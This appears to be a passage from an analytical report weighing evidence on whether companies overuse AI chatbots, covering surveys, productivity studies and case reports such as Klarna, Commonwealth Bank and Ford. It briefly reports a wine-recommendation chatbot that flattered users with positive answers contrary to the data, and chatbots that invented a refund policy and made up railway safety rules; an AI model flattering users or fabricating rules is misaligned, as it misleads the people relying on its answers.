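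Several software vendors have surveyed workers about the time they spend fixing AI output. Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed more than 1,100 US users of AI. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026) reports that 58% of them say they spend at least three hours a week revising or redoing AI output, yet 92% say AI makes them more productive. Both answers can be true, because three hours of corrections still save time if doing the work by hand would have taken six.

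HR Dive reports that Zety, which sells CV-writing tools, estimated from a survey that most workers spend "up to six hours or more" a week correcting workslop. Because that phrase could mean any number of hours, Zety's question about standards is more useful. Only 39% of workers said workslop was completely unacceptable and got corrected, while 31% said it was unacceptable but tolerated. Surveys that measure only time spent correcting workslop would miss the harm done by workslop that people tolerate.

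*AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work say they have relied on its output without evaluating it. Someone who relied on unchecked output once, for an unimportant email, would presumably count, so the figure doesn't show how often unchecked errors reach colleagues.

### Harder work

AI could also make work more exhausting while saving time. *From Gains to Strains* (Feng, Afroz and Sarma, 2026) surveyed 442 software developers, recruited largely through open-source communities. Greater AI adoption was associated with more reported burnout, through heavier workloads and pressure from developers' organisations. Developers with more time to learn the tools or more control over their work reported less burnout.

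This pattern doesn't show that AI caused the strain. The workload questions were general, such as whether people often had more work than they could do well. Employers that overload their staff may also be more likely to push them to use AI, and overloaded people have good reason to try it. Following the same developers before and after they adopted AI would help separate these explanations.

The JetBrains survey's results were more mixed. Among technical staff who used coding agents, 51% said the agents reduced their mental load and 31% said the agents increased it. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired." These answers were almost unrelated to the hours people said they had saved, so an employer can't assume that someone who works faster with AI finds the work easier.

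Part of the reason may be that checking is a different kind of work from writing. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, argues that a writer usually knows when a draft is good enough, while a checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or when to stop looking. Wilkins (2026) reports this argument in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* and concludes that AI is more trouble than it's worth. Feigh's description of checking is convincing, but Wilkins's conclusion is too strong, because in several of the experiments described earlier, people with AI finished sooner and produced better work, even after dealing with its mistakes.

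AI can also make it harder to tell which work needs checking. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work, conducted by an AI interviewer from Anthropic. They argue that careful and careless work now look alike, and that some of the effort AI removes returns as prompting, checking and repair. Where hidden effort came up, people created or accepted ambiguity about it in 82% of cases and resisted it in under 6%. If polish is no longer a sign of care, recipients may have to check good documents as thoroughly as bad ones. The interviews lasted only 10 to 15 minutes and nobody timed any work, so they can't show how much checking this adds.

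### Knowledge decay

Matthias Holweg of Oxford and Thomas Davenport of Babson College argue in *Harvard Business Review* that AI errors build up in a company's documents, colleagues base further work on them, and the company gradually knows less about its own business. They call this knowledge decay. According to The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026), nobody has yet tested the idea in controlled studies, and their article only brings together existing evidence.

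Whether errors keep building up depends on how quickly people correct them. Suppose staff add 10 errors a month to a company's reference documents and correct a fifth of the existing ones each month. The number of errors settles at 50. If AI doubles the rate of new errors, it settles at 100, which is worse but stable. The continuing decline that Holweg and Davenport describe would also require people to become worse at correcting errors, perhaps because they have stopped learning the subject themselves. AI could also reduce the number of errors by finding old ones that nobody had time to look for.

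Survey evidence on this is thin. More than a third of workers in a survey by the software vendor BambooHR said knowledge in their organisation passes mainly through AI tools, according to HR Dive. This doesn't show that the knowledge is wrong or that people have lost it, though it may worry anyone who values mentoring. A company could test directly whether its internal knowledge is decaying by having experts check a random sample of its internal documents every six months and record the number of errors and how long each had been there.

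### A fair comparison

An employer could measure how AI affects colleagues' time by giving a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of its teams. Choosing whole teams would keep most of the AI-assisted work away from the comparison group. Researchers would record the time that senders and recipients spend on each piece of work, and count the pieces sent to detect any extra work created only because of AI. Graders who didn't know which teams had the chatbot would score the finished work. Unlike the workslop survey, this design would include good AI work and bad human work.

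*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* comes closest to this, because it used records of documents that several people had edited. Time savings were largest on documents where the person with Copilot did most of the editing but at least one colleague also contributed. People with Copilot finished these more than three days sooner, a reduction of about 25%. If their drafts had regularly left co-editors with a lot to fix, we would expect the documents to have taken longer. But the estimates are imprecise, and a document can be ready sooner even if people spend more hours on it. The comparison also leaves out colleagues who only had to read the result.

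## Surveys of firms and records of output

The time that staff save or lose by using chatbots, and the time their colleagues lose as a result, should eventually affect what their employer sells, spends or earns. AI use is widespread, yet most executives say it has made little difference to their firms so far. Overuse could be the reason, but firms may also be using AI too little, the benefits may take time to appear, or the figures may not measure them.

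### What executives report

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms used AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the US, but 89% reported that it had no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. The others chose a band, such as a rise of less than 5% or of more than 5%. The researchers treated these two bands as rises of 2.5% and 7.5%, and estimated an average gain of 0.29% across all firms. Executives expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years, although 60% expected none.

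The 89% includes firms that don't use AI. If every firm that reported an effect used AI, about 16% of users reported one. The survey is also rather indirect evidence about chatbots, because it counted robots, self-driving vehicles and machine learning as AI, and only 41% of firms used language models to generate text.

Yotzov and colleagues show that past sales forecasts by the executives they surveyed tracked actual sales. But an executive can forecast total sales without knowing how much AI contributes to them. Knowing AI's contribution requires estimating what the firm would have sold without AI, and few firms have a comparison group.

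Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 US finance executives at about the same time. On average, these executives thought AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025. The researchers also asked how AI had changed revenue and employment, which gives a second estimate:

productivity gain ≈ change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

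If AI raises revenue by 0.5% and cuts employment by 0.1%, for example, revenue per employee rises by about 0.6%. The executives' answers implied gains of only about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services, and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably arises because revenue takes time to arrive and sales figures don't yet reflect better quality. Or the executives may have overestimated the gain in productivity, as METR's programmers did. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, because both estimates are based on the same people's impressions.

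*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey. Among those whose organisations used AI, 37% said it had contributed to operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Yet 80% of respondents who used AI in their own work said it had made them more productive. Both can be true, because someone who saves an hour a week will say that AI helps, but that hour won't appear in the company's accounts. Many respondents also had to guess at the effect on profit, since the survey included staff well below the top.

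The McKinsey survey is another reason to be cautious about the expected gain of 1.4%. In 2025, 32% of its respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% said it had done so. Forecasts of productivity may be more accurate than forecasts of job cuts, but these respondents expected AI to change their organisations faster than it did.

Other surveys give very different results. *The AI Value Levers* (Schatsky, 2026) compares several, including one by the consultancy Deloitte and another by the Wharton School and a marketing consultancy. The table shows how much the results depend on the questions asked, although the samples also differ.

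| Effect of AI | Share reporting it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in sales per employee over three years | 11% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Higher revenue | 20% | Deloitte, in Schatsky |
| Some contribution to operating profit | 37% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Lower costs | 40% | Deloitte, in Schatsky |
| A positive return on investment | 74% | Wharton, in Schatsky |

Stefano Puntoni, one of the Wharton researchers, told Schatsky that the team's figures for return on investment are best seen as reflecting the "vibe". Most of the other figures in the table are also impressions, so none of them is a reliable estimate of how many firms profit from AI.

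### The claim that 95% of companies get no return

The best-known figure comes from MIT NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab, and is more pessimistic than any of these. Its report *The GenAI Divide* (2025) claims that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on generative AI. Fortune (2025) reported that the claim worried investors, and Schatsky repeats it as a finding about companies that had invested in the technology.

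Elsewhere the same report gives a success rate for pilots rather than companies. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes a passage in which 5% of "integrated AI pilots" are producing millions in value, while most have no measurable effect on profit and loss. The share of companies with a successful pilot could be much higher. If each company ran ten pilots, each with an independent 5% chance of success, 95% of pilots would fail, but about 40% of companies would have at least one that succeeded.

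Requiring millions in value would also exclude many worthwhile projects. If a pilot saves each of 50 people an hour a week, and their time costs $60 an hour, it saves $150,000 over a 50-week year. That could easily justify 50 chatbot licences, but it is far below a million dollars and would not be noticeable in a large company's accounts. "No measurable impact" can mean that nobody could measure the impact. In an early article on the report, Fortune (2025) describes success differently again, as "rapid revenue acceleration", which a tool that only cuts costs could never achieve.

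The sample can't support such a precise figure either. According to the trade site PPC Land, the researchers examined more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 leaders at four industry conferences. Fortune's early article instead mentions 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Five per cent of 52 organisations is two or three. Even in a random sample of that size, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate between about 1% and 16%. People at industry conferences are not a random sample of business leaders, and companies choose which projects to disclose.

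The figure also covers only formal investments, so it leaves out much of the everyday chatbot use that concerns critics of overuse. The same researchers found that staff at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions, according to another Fortune (2025) article. An employee who saves time with a personal account would not count towards the 5%.

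NANDA develops technical standards for networks of AI agents, so it could benefit if companies believed that current tools were failing. Fortune found no sign that this had influenced the results. The report is reasonable evidence that many corporate AI projects had no visible effect on profits by mid-2025, and later evidence also indicates that large gains are rare. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, only about 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its value significant. Companies without gains that large may still have smaller ones that are worthwhile.

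### Records of activity and results

Chatterji and colleagues found that organisations used the corporate version of ChatGPT for varied tasks, including legal work and finance. Early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones. Organisations that had adopted it by June 2025 generated about four times as many output tokens the following March, so the growth in use did not come only from new customers.

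OpenAI has an interest in presenting wide use as a sign of success, but the bigger problem is that the study doesn't measure what the staff produced. We would expect wide use if chatbots helped with many tasks, but also if people tried them on everything, whether or not they helped.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of both AI use and finished work for 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests that each engineer merged. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review, and merging adds it to the product. The company put no limit on AI spending.

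Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused only part of this increase, and the size of that part is uncertain. He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier months and with co-workers whose AI use had not changed, and their main estimate is a gain of 46%. Two other methods, designed for cases where people adopt a tool at different times, give 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the usual threshold. They argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

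The records show little sign that developers split the same work into more pull requests to meet the company's target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the main increase began when each developer started using AI, not when the company announced its goal. But a language model can easily write more code than a task needs, so longer pull requests don't prove that developers achieved more. He and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't show what the extra code was worth.

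The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat. This is good evidence against a large increase in obviously broken code, but weak evidence about subtler faults, because someone has to notice a fault before they can undo it. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, but the study can't show whether they caught the faults that human reviewers would have caught.

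Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. By the main estimate, AI accounted for about 14 of the 44 monthly pull requests, at a cost of about $61 each. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, an extra pull request covers that cost if it is worth 37 minutes of work. This calculation leaves out reviewers' time and assumes that somebody needed the code.

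The gains within the company also varied with the age of the project. Adopting AI raised submissions by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% result could be due to chance. METR's first trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, also took place on large, established projects. A manager who saw only the company's average might push developers to use AI equally in new and old projects.

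### From writing code to releasing software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traced the effect of AI through to finished software. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The data covered more than 100,000 people on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

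| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company that counted lines of code would think its developers had become 17 times as productive, while one that counted releases would see a gain of 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort later in the process. In a simplified version with two steps of equal weight, this gives:

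output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and review both start at 1, and AI doubles the amount of code while review stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Once developers have doubled their code, writing more adds almost nothing unless review speeds up too, so using AI to write more would be overuse even if every line were correct. The company that He and colleagues studied may have avoided some of this bottleneck by letting AI do more of the reviewing.

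The gain in useful software could be larger than 30% if each release contains more features than before, or smaller if developers take up new tools just as they become busier. Adopters of one non-AI tool made 14% more commits than their matched counterparts, and adopters of another made 23% more, which suggests some bias from this timing. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

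Producing more software doesn't necessarily lead to more use of it. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in three of four large app marketplaces and had changed little in the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found the good ones yet.

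### Four explanations for small measured effects

Light use could explain most of what executives report. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 28% of executives didn't use AI in a typical week and another 41% used it for an hour at most. The average was about 1.5 hours, which is approximate because the researchers had to assign a number of hours to each band. US employees in a parallel survey averaged 1.8 hours, counting non-users as zero. Field experiments typically find gains of 15–30%. Applied to 1.8 hours, that is 16 to 32 minutes a week, or 0.7% to 1.4% of a 40-hour week, a change few executives would notice.

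Light use of AI is underuse only if more use would be worthwhile. People may already use AI on the tasks that suit it best, so doubling the hours they use it would less than double the gain. But some firms seem to be held back by problems they could fix. Baslandze and colleagues report that 36% of firms gave an untrained workforce as a reason for not investing in AI, while 42% thought the technology was too immature. That judgement of the technology may have been sensible for their work, or it may have been outdated.

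Overuse would also produce small effects if losses on unsuitable tasks offset gains elsewhere. Suppose AI cuts the time for suitable tasks by 25% and lengthens unsuitable ones by 19%, the slowdown in METR's first trial. The gains and losses would cancel out only if unsuitable tasks made up about 57% of the work people do with AI, measured by how long it would take without AI. That share seems too high for most offices, since even at the medical-device company with the usage quota, only about 31% of queries were repeated or off-task. Even so, if 30% of the work were unsuitable, the average time saving would fall from 25% to about 12%.

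The benefits may also arrive late, as in the productivity J-curve. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used a language model to read large US companies' annual reports and score how deeply each company used AI. They found a J-shaped relationship with profit margins, which dipped at intermediate levels of adoption and were highest at the companies that used AI most deeply, but no link with revenue per employee. The researchers don't claim that AI caused the higher margins, and companies that were already profitable could more easily afford to invest in it. The McKinsey results fit the idea of delayed benefits less well. The share of respondents whose organisations were expanding AI across the business rose from 38% to 44% in a year, while the share reporting any effect on profit did not change. But a year may be too short for gains to appear.

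Poor measurement is the remaining explanation, and it is almost certainly part of the answer. If an insurer uses AI to make fewer mistakes on claims and charges the same premiums, its customers benefit but its sales per employee may not change. Even a real rise in sales is hard to detect when it is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups of firms, at the usual level of significance, researchers need about:

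firms in each group = 15.7 × (spread between firms / size of the effect)²

If growth in sales per employee has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and AI adds 1 point, researchers need about 1,570 firms that use AI and as many that don't to detect the effect. An executive with one firm and no comparison group has little chance of noticing it.

These explanations can all apply to the same firm, and the executive surveys can't show how much each contributes. The surveys are therefore weak evidence that overuse is widespread, and equally weak evidence that firms should use AI more.

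### Data that would separate the explanations

A large insurer could test whether it overuses or underuses AI by randomly assigning its claims teams to three groups. One group would receive training and encouragement to try more uses, another would stop the uses that its own staff rate as least helpful, and the third would carry on as before. The insurer would record the full cost of each correctly settled claim, including checking and corrections. If costs fell relative to the third group, that would show underuse in the case of the first group and overuse in the case of the second. Both could happen, since the two groups would change different uses, and the insurer would then know which uses to expand and which to drop.

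To test for delay, the insurer could compare experienced users with newcomers, as described earlier, but randomly assign whole teams to start at different times. It would have to keep some teams waiting about a year, which may be difficult if staff already use chatbots on their personal accounts.

The same records would show whether executives reported no effect because they used the wrong measure. For example, teams with AI might have settled claims more cheaply or accurately while the insurer's sales per employee stayed the same.

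Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year, and they could ask executives whether their firm had measured the effect of AI or was estimating it. They could also follow the firms that were already using AI heavily in 2025. If delay is the main explanation, those firms should report larger gains by 2028 than they do now, and larger than those of similar firms that started later.

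## Case reports: deployments that were narrowed or reversed

Surveys of executives average over many uses of AI, so they can't show how any one of them went wrong. Reports on single deployments sometimes can, because companies that change course often explain why. Strictly speaking, a failed deployment is overuse only if even a good model, properly set up and checked, would do the task worse than the best alternative. If the task was suitable but the organisation set the system up badly, used a model that has since been replaced by a better one, or didn't check the results, it should fix the problem and carry on.

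| Organisation | Task | What it did next | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Answering customers' questions | Kept AI for simple questions and recruited people for harder ones | Wrong task, for the harder questions |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | Sorting incoming calls | Reversed 45 job cuts and expanded its use of AI | Missing checks |
| CellarTracker | Recommending wines | Rewrote the instructions, then launched | Poor set-up |
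| Cando Rail | Explaining safety rules | Dropped the project for the time being | Weaker model |
| Ford | Checking vehicle quality | Put 350 experienced engineers on quality and kept the AI | Poor set-up |

### Klarna's customer service assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched an assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024 to handle customers' enquiries, such as whether a payment has gone through. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reports the company's claim that, after one month, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of all its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also said that customers resolved their enquiries in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and that repeat enquiries fell by 25%. If an agent works 160 hours a month, these figures imply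 that each conversation replaced only about three minutes of an agent's time, so most of the questions must have been simple.

Klarna used AI so widely mainly to save money. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the trade site CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and of an assistant that couldn't handle complicated questions. But Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant in 2024, found that it recited Klarna's help documents, made nothing up and quickly passed the conversation to a person. If most customers with hard questions reached a person that quickly, the assistant did them little harm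 beyond a short delay.

None of these accounts quantifies the harm to customers or any business Klarna lost. The reversal was also smaller than the headlines suggested. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reports that it began with two freelance agents, at a time when Klarna was still paying other companies for "the few thousand human agents" who answered its customers. People had therefore been answering the harder questions all along. Mitchell's *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski later said nobody at Klarna had lost their job to the assistant, because the company had reduced its outsourcing and left vacancies unfilled. His claim does not count any outsourced agents whose contracts ended, and CX Dive reports that Klarna did lay people off.

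The workload of Klarna's assistant grew after the supposed retreat, and by November 2025 it was doing the work of 853 agents. Siemiatkowski said it was reliable on simple tasks, while more complex ones quickly went to people (Seetharaman, Mukherjee and Hu, 2025, *Business leaders agree AI is the future*). Klarna has since recruited some of its keenest customers to answer questions part-time. In February 2026, Siemiatkowski said a growing share of Klarna's staff would be supporting customers (Mukherjee, 2026, *Sweden's Klarna surpasses $1 billion in fourth-quarter revenue*).

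The assistant is a reasonably well-documented case of broad use that held up for simple questions. More than a year after the launch, it was still handling two-thirds of enquiries. According to Klarna's results, as reported by CX Dive, customer service costs per transaction fell from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, while customer satisfaction remained steady. Siemiatkowski put the total saving at $60 million by November 2025. Klarna's reported spending on customer service and operations still rose by 20% in the third quarter, from $44 million a year earlier to $53 million, but like-for-like revenue grew by 26%. The assistant could have saved money despite this rise if Klarna would otherwise have spent even more.

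These are all Klarna's own figures, and they probably overstate the assistant's benefits. Klarna measures the fall in cost per transaction from about a year before the launch, so part of it must have another cause. The assistant is also being compared with a weak alternative. Siemiatkowski admitted that Klarna had not been especially good at phone menus and FAQ pages, and March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, suggests this is why other companies have struggled to match its results. A better help page might have achieved some of the same saving for much less money.

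Klarna's claim that customers are as satisfied with the AI as with human staff is also hard to interpret, because the two handle different questions. Suppose staff satisfy 90% of customers who ask simple questions and 75% of those who ask hard ones, while the AI handles only simple questions and satisfies 80% of those customers. If four-fifths of the questions left for staff are hard, staff satisfy 78% of their customers overall. The AI then scores slightly higher than staff, even though staff would satisfy more customers on the same questions.

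Using the assistant for simple questions still looks like a good decision. Harder questions were probably the wrong task for it in 2024, and it was overuse to let it keep customers with those questions from reaching someone who could help. A current model could no doubt answer many of the questions the original couldn't, and Klarna planned a second-generation assistant for 2026. But some customers want a person however good the answer is. Verizon, a US telecoms company, is also returning to human agents after trying to hand calls to AI. Ivan Berg, who leads some of its AI work, guessed that 40% of consumers like the idea of talking to a human and are frustrated when they can't. Verizon still uses AI to screen its calls and direct them to a person or a self-service system.

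Klarna could find out which questions to leave to its chatbot and which to give to people by sending a random half of its moderately difficult questions straight to people. It would then compare the two groups on the cost of each resolved problem, the number of customers who had to come back, and how much customers spent with Klarna over the following year.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In June 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, put a voice bot on its customer enquiries line. The bot asked callers what they wanted and passed them to a suitable specialist when necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank wanted it to handle simple queries so staff could focus on more complicated ones. In late July the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week (ITPro).

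Staff gave a different account. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* claims that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. After the union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the bank reversed its decision. It told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised and let the 45 employees keep their jobs, move within the bank or take redundancy. They had spent several weeks not knowing whether they would have a job. The bank did not say how much the episode cost.

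The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. If 5,000 more people a week had wanted to ring the bank and the bot had dealt with 2,000 of them, the bank would have received 3,000 more calls a week than before, but 2,000 fewer than it would have without the bot.

Even on the bank's own figure, the job cuts look too large. If a call takes 10 minutes of staff time, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, which is a week's work for nine people. Each avoided call would have had to save about 50 minutes to justify cutting 45 jobs. A manager could have raised this question in five minutes, though it doesn't prove that the bank's sums were wrong, because the bot may also have shortened the calls it passed on.

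The failure here was a missing check on a staffing forecast, not on what the bot told customers. Neither the bank nor the union claimed in its statement that the bot had sorted calls badly, so the reversal is not evidence that answering the phone was the wrong task for AI. The bank could have kept all 45 people for another three months and watched the number of calls. This would have cost about eleven years of one person's salary, a modest amount for a bank of its size, and some of those people were evidently needed anyway.

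Commonwealth Bank went on to use more AI. In July 2026 it rolled out a customer service platform built with Microsoft, which handles over two million conversations a month by voice and message and replaces several older systems. The rollout suggests the bank didn't conclude from the affair that AI was unsuitable for customer service. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) reports the bank's claim that the platform already resolves more enquiries from start to finish. A resolution rate means little until we know how many of those customers rang back, so it is too early to count the platform as a success.

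### A wine adviser and a railway rulebook

CellarTracker, an app for wine collectors, used OpenAI's technology to build an AI sommelier in the spring of 2025 that was meant to give frank recommendations based on each person's taste. It did well enough when people asked for general suggestions. But when they asked about a particular vintage, its answers stayed positive even if all the app's data about them indicated that they would dislike the wine. Language models have a well-known tendency to please the user, called sycophancy, and CellarTracker's chief executive, Eric LeVine, told Seetharaman and colleagues that it was a struggle to get any model to be critical.

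CellarTracker fixed the problem through six weeks of trial and error, partly by writing instructions that allowed the model to give negative answers. It did this before launching the feature, so the problem mainly took up developers' time. The case is best classed as poor set-up rather than the wrong task because the company eventually got honest answers, although LeVine said every model had the same problem.

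It's less clear that a language model was the best tool. An ordinary recommendation algorithm predicts the score a customer would give a wine, without a chatbot's bias towards politeness. CellarTracker could have used one to predict whether the customer would like the wine, and used the language model only to word the answer. Either way, the company could test for flattery by asking the sommelier about wines that customers had already tried and disliked, and counting how many it recommended.

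Cando Rail and Terminals, a North American railway services company, tested a chatbot to help employees study safety reports and training materials. The models couldn't reliably summarise the Canadian Rail Operating Rules, a document of roughly 100 pages. They omitted some rules, misinterpreted others and occasionally made up new ones. "We all thought it'd be the easy button," said Jeremy Nielsen, Cando's general manager. The company has paused the project and is testing other ideas. By the time of the pause, it had spent $300,000 on developing all its AI products, not only this chatbot.

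The most likely cause is the model. Cando ran its test in 2025, when models often missed material in the middle of long documents. A current model should handle a hundred pages much better, and Cando could easily check this by putting the same questions to one.

Even a better model might not be good enough, because a wrong safety rule can do so much harm. If the chatbot saves an employee 5 minutes per lookup, but once in every 1,000 lookups gives a wrong rule that nobody notices, then by Lijo's break-even calculation it is worth using only if the harm from the average mistake is less than the loss of 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours, of work. The harm from a derailment would be vastly greater. If the chatbot showed the relevant passage and employees read it, most of that risk would disappear, along with some of the time saved. Cando discovered the problem in a test and stopped, which is how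 an organisation ought to find out that a use doesn't work.

Prosus, a Dutch technology investor, has an in-house agent meant to answer questions about the companies it owns. In late 2025 the agent couldn't always identify which neighbourhoods belong to Berlin or interpret "last week". This looks like another problem of set-up, since a new analyst would also need to learn how the company defines its sales areas and reporting weeks. Euro Beinat, Prosus's head of AI, similarly said that a lot of knowledge has to go into these tools before they work well.

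### Ford's quality checks

The most prominent reversal of 2026 was in engineering at Ford, which had come to rely increasingly on automated systems to check vehicle quality. In June the company said that the systems had fallen short and that it had put about 350 veteran engineers to work on quality. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had wrongly expected that "just introducing artificial intelligence" and giving it the design requirements would produce a good product.

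SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that Ford hired, promoted or brought back 350 engineers over three years, and that many but not all of them were former employees. The engineers look for likely points of failure before a part reaches the factory floor. The story is often simplified to say that Ford sacked all 350, replaced them with AI and then begged them to return.

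We don't know what the original mistake cost. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that lower warranty and recall costs were now worth "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars, but this figure covers all of the quality improvement, some of which may be unrelated to replacing AI's judgement. In the same week as Poon's remarks, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's new-car quality survey for the first time in sixteen years. A Ford spokesperson told Bussewitz (2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*) that AI, combined with the engineers' expertise, had been important to these gains.

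If that is right, Ford's mistake was to give the systems a list of requirements without the knowledge of people who had seen parts fail. That is poor set-up, and would count as overuse only if the engineers did better without the AI than with it. The case is also very weak evidence about current chatbots, because the accounts describe automated quality systems and do not mention a general-purpose chatbot, and Ford had been adding engineers for up to three years before it spoke publicly.

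### Which cases become public

Suppose 1,000 companies deploy a chatbot, and it works at 900 and fails at 100, a failure rate of 10%. If reporters cover 20% of the failures and 1% of the successes, the public hears of 20 failures and nine successes, so 69% of the known cases are failures. If instead companies hide their failures and advertise their successes, so that the public hears of 2% of the failures and 5% of the successes, the known cases are two failures and 45 successes, a failure rate of about 4%.

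Both things happen, so we can't tell from the published cases whether the true failure rate is higher or lower than it looks. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which sells tests for recruiting and assessing staff, told Bussewitz that employers don't always announce when they reverse job cuts, since shareholders may have liked the original cuts. Forrester estimates that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI and expects half of the layoffs to be quietly reversed, often offshore or at lower pay (Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*). But an employer that rehires offshore may have wanted cheaper staff all along.

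SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes an online SHL survey of 2,036 employed adults in the US and the UK, in which nearly one in five Americans said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had later asked them to come back. That figure can't be right, because it would mean that some 30 million of the roughly 160 million people who work in the US had been replaced and asked back, whereas Bussewitz describes AI-related job cuts as affecting tens of thousands. Some respondents may have been thinking of a task they lost to software and later got back. The survey can't be used to estimate how often AI deployments fail.

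Companies also have reasons to give AI the credit. Klarna (2026) told investors that revenue had grown by 104% since the end of 2022 while headcount fell by 49%, and attributed its changing costs to AI. However, its assistant didn't exist for the first year of that period. Leggett wondered whether Klarna's claims of savings had more to do with looking good before its public share offering in September 2025. A company that wants to cut jobs anyway can also present the cuts as innovation. The Finance Sector Union accused Commonwealth Bank of this, though the union has its own interest in describing the affair that way. When a project fails, managers may find it less embarrassing to blame the technology than to admit they planned it badly.

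The most memorable failures are often poor evidence of overuse. McDonald's tried AI at its drive-throughs for three years before giving up, and Ivanova mentions that the system once tried to add bacon to an ice cream and gave another customer an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. Any system that takes orders for three years will produce a few absurd ones, and so will human staff. To know whether this was overuse, we would need the share of orders that went wrong with the AI and with staff, and the cost of each. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to pay a customer $880 after arguing that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. This shows that a company can be liable for an unchecked answer, but a chatbot that made one such mistake in 100,000 conversations could still be well worth having.

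IBM's use of AI in human resources has been reported as both a failure and a success. Information Age lists IBM among the companies that replaced people with AI and later rehired them, in IBM's case in human resources. Yet Illingworth reports that IBM's human resources agent answers 94% of queries. Both can be true if the agent does the routine work and IBM needs people for the remaining 6% or for other jobs. Either report alone would mislead readers about whether IBM had overused AI, and neither includes the number of employees who got a wrong answer.

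## Judging a use before deployment: benchmarks, simpler tools and pilots

CellarTracker and Cando Rail found the faults in their chatbots during testing, but Commonwealth Bank found its mistake only after announcing job cuts. Benchmarks, simpler tools and other companies' experience can help an organisation rule out bad uses cheaply, but it usually has to run a pilot in a particular office to find out whether a chatbot is worth its cost there.

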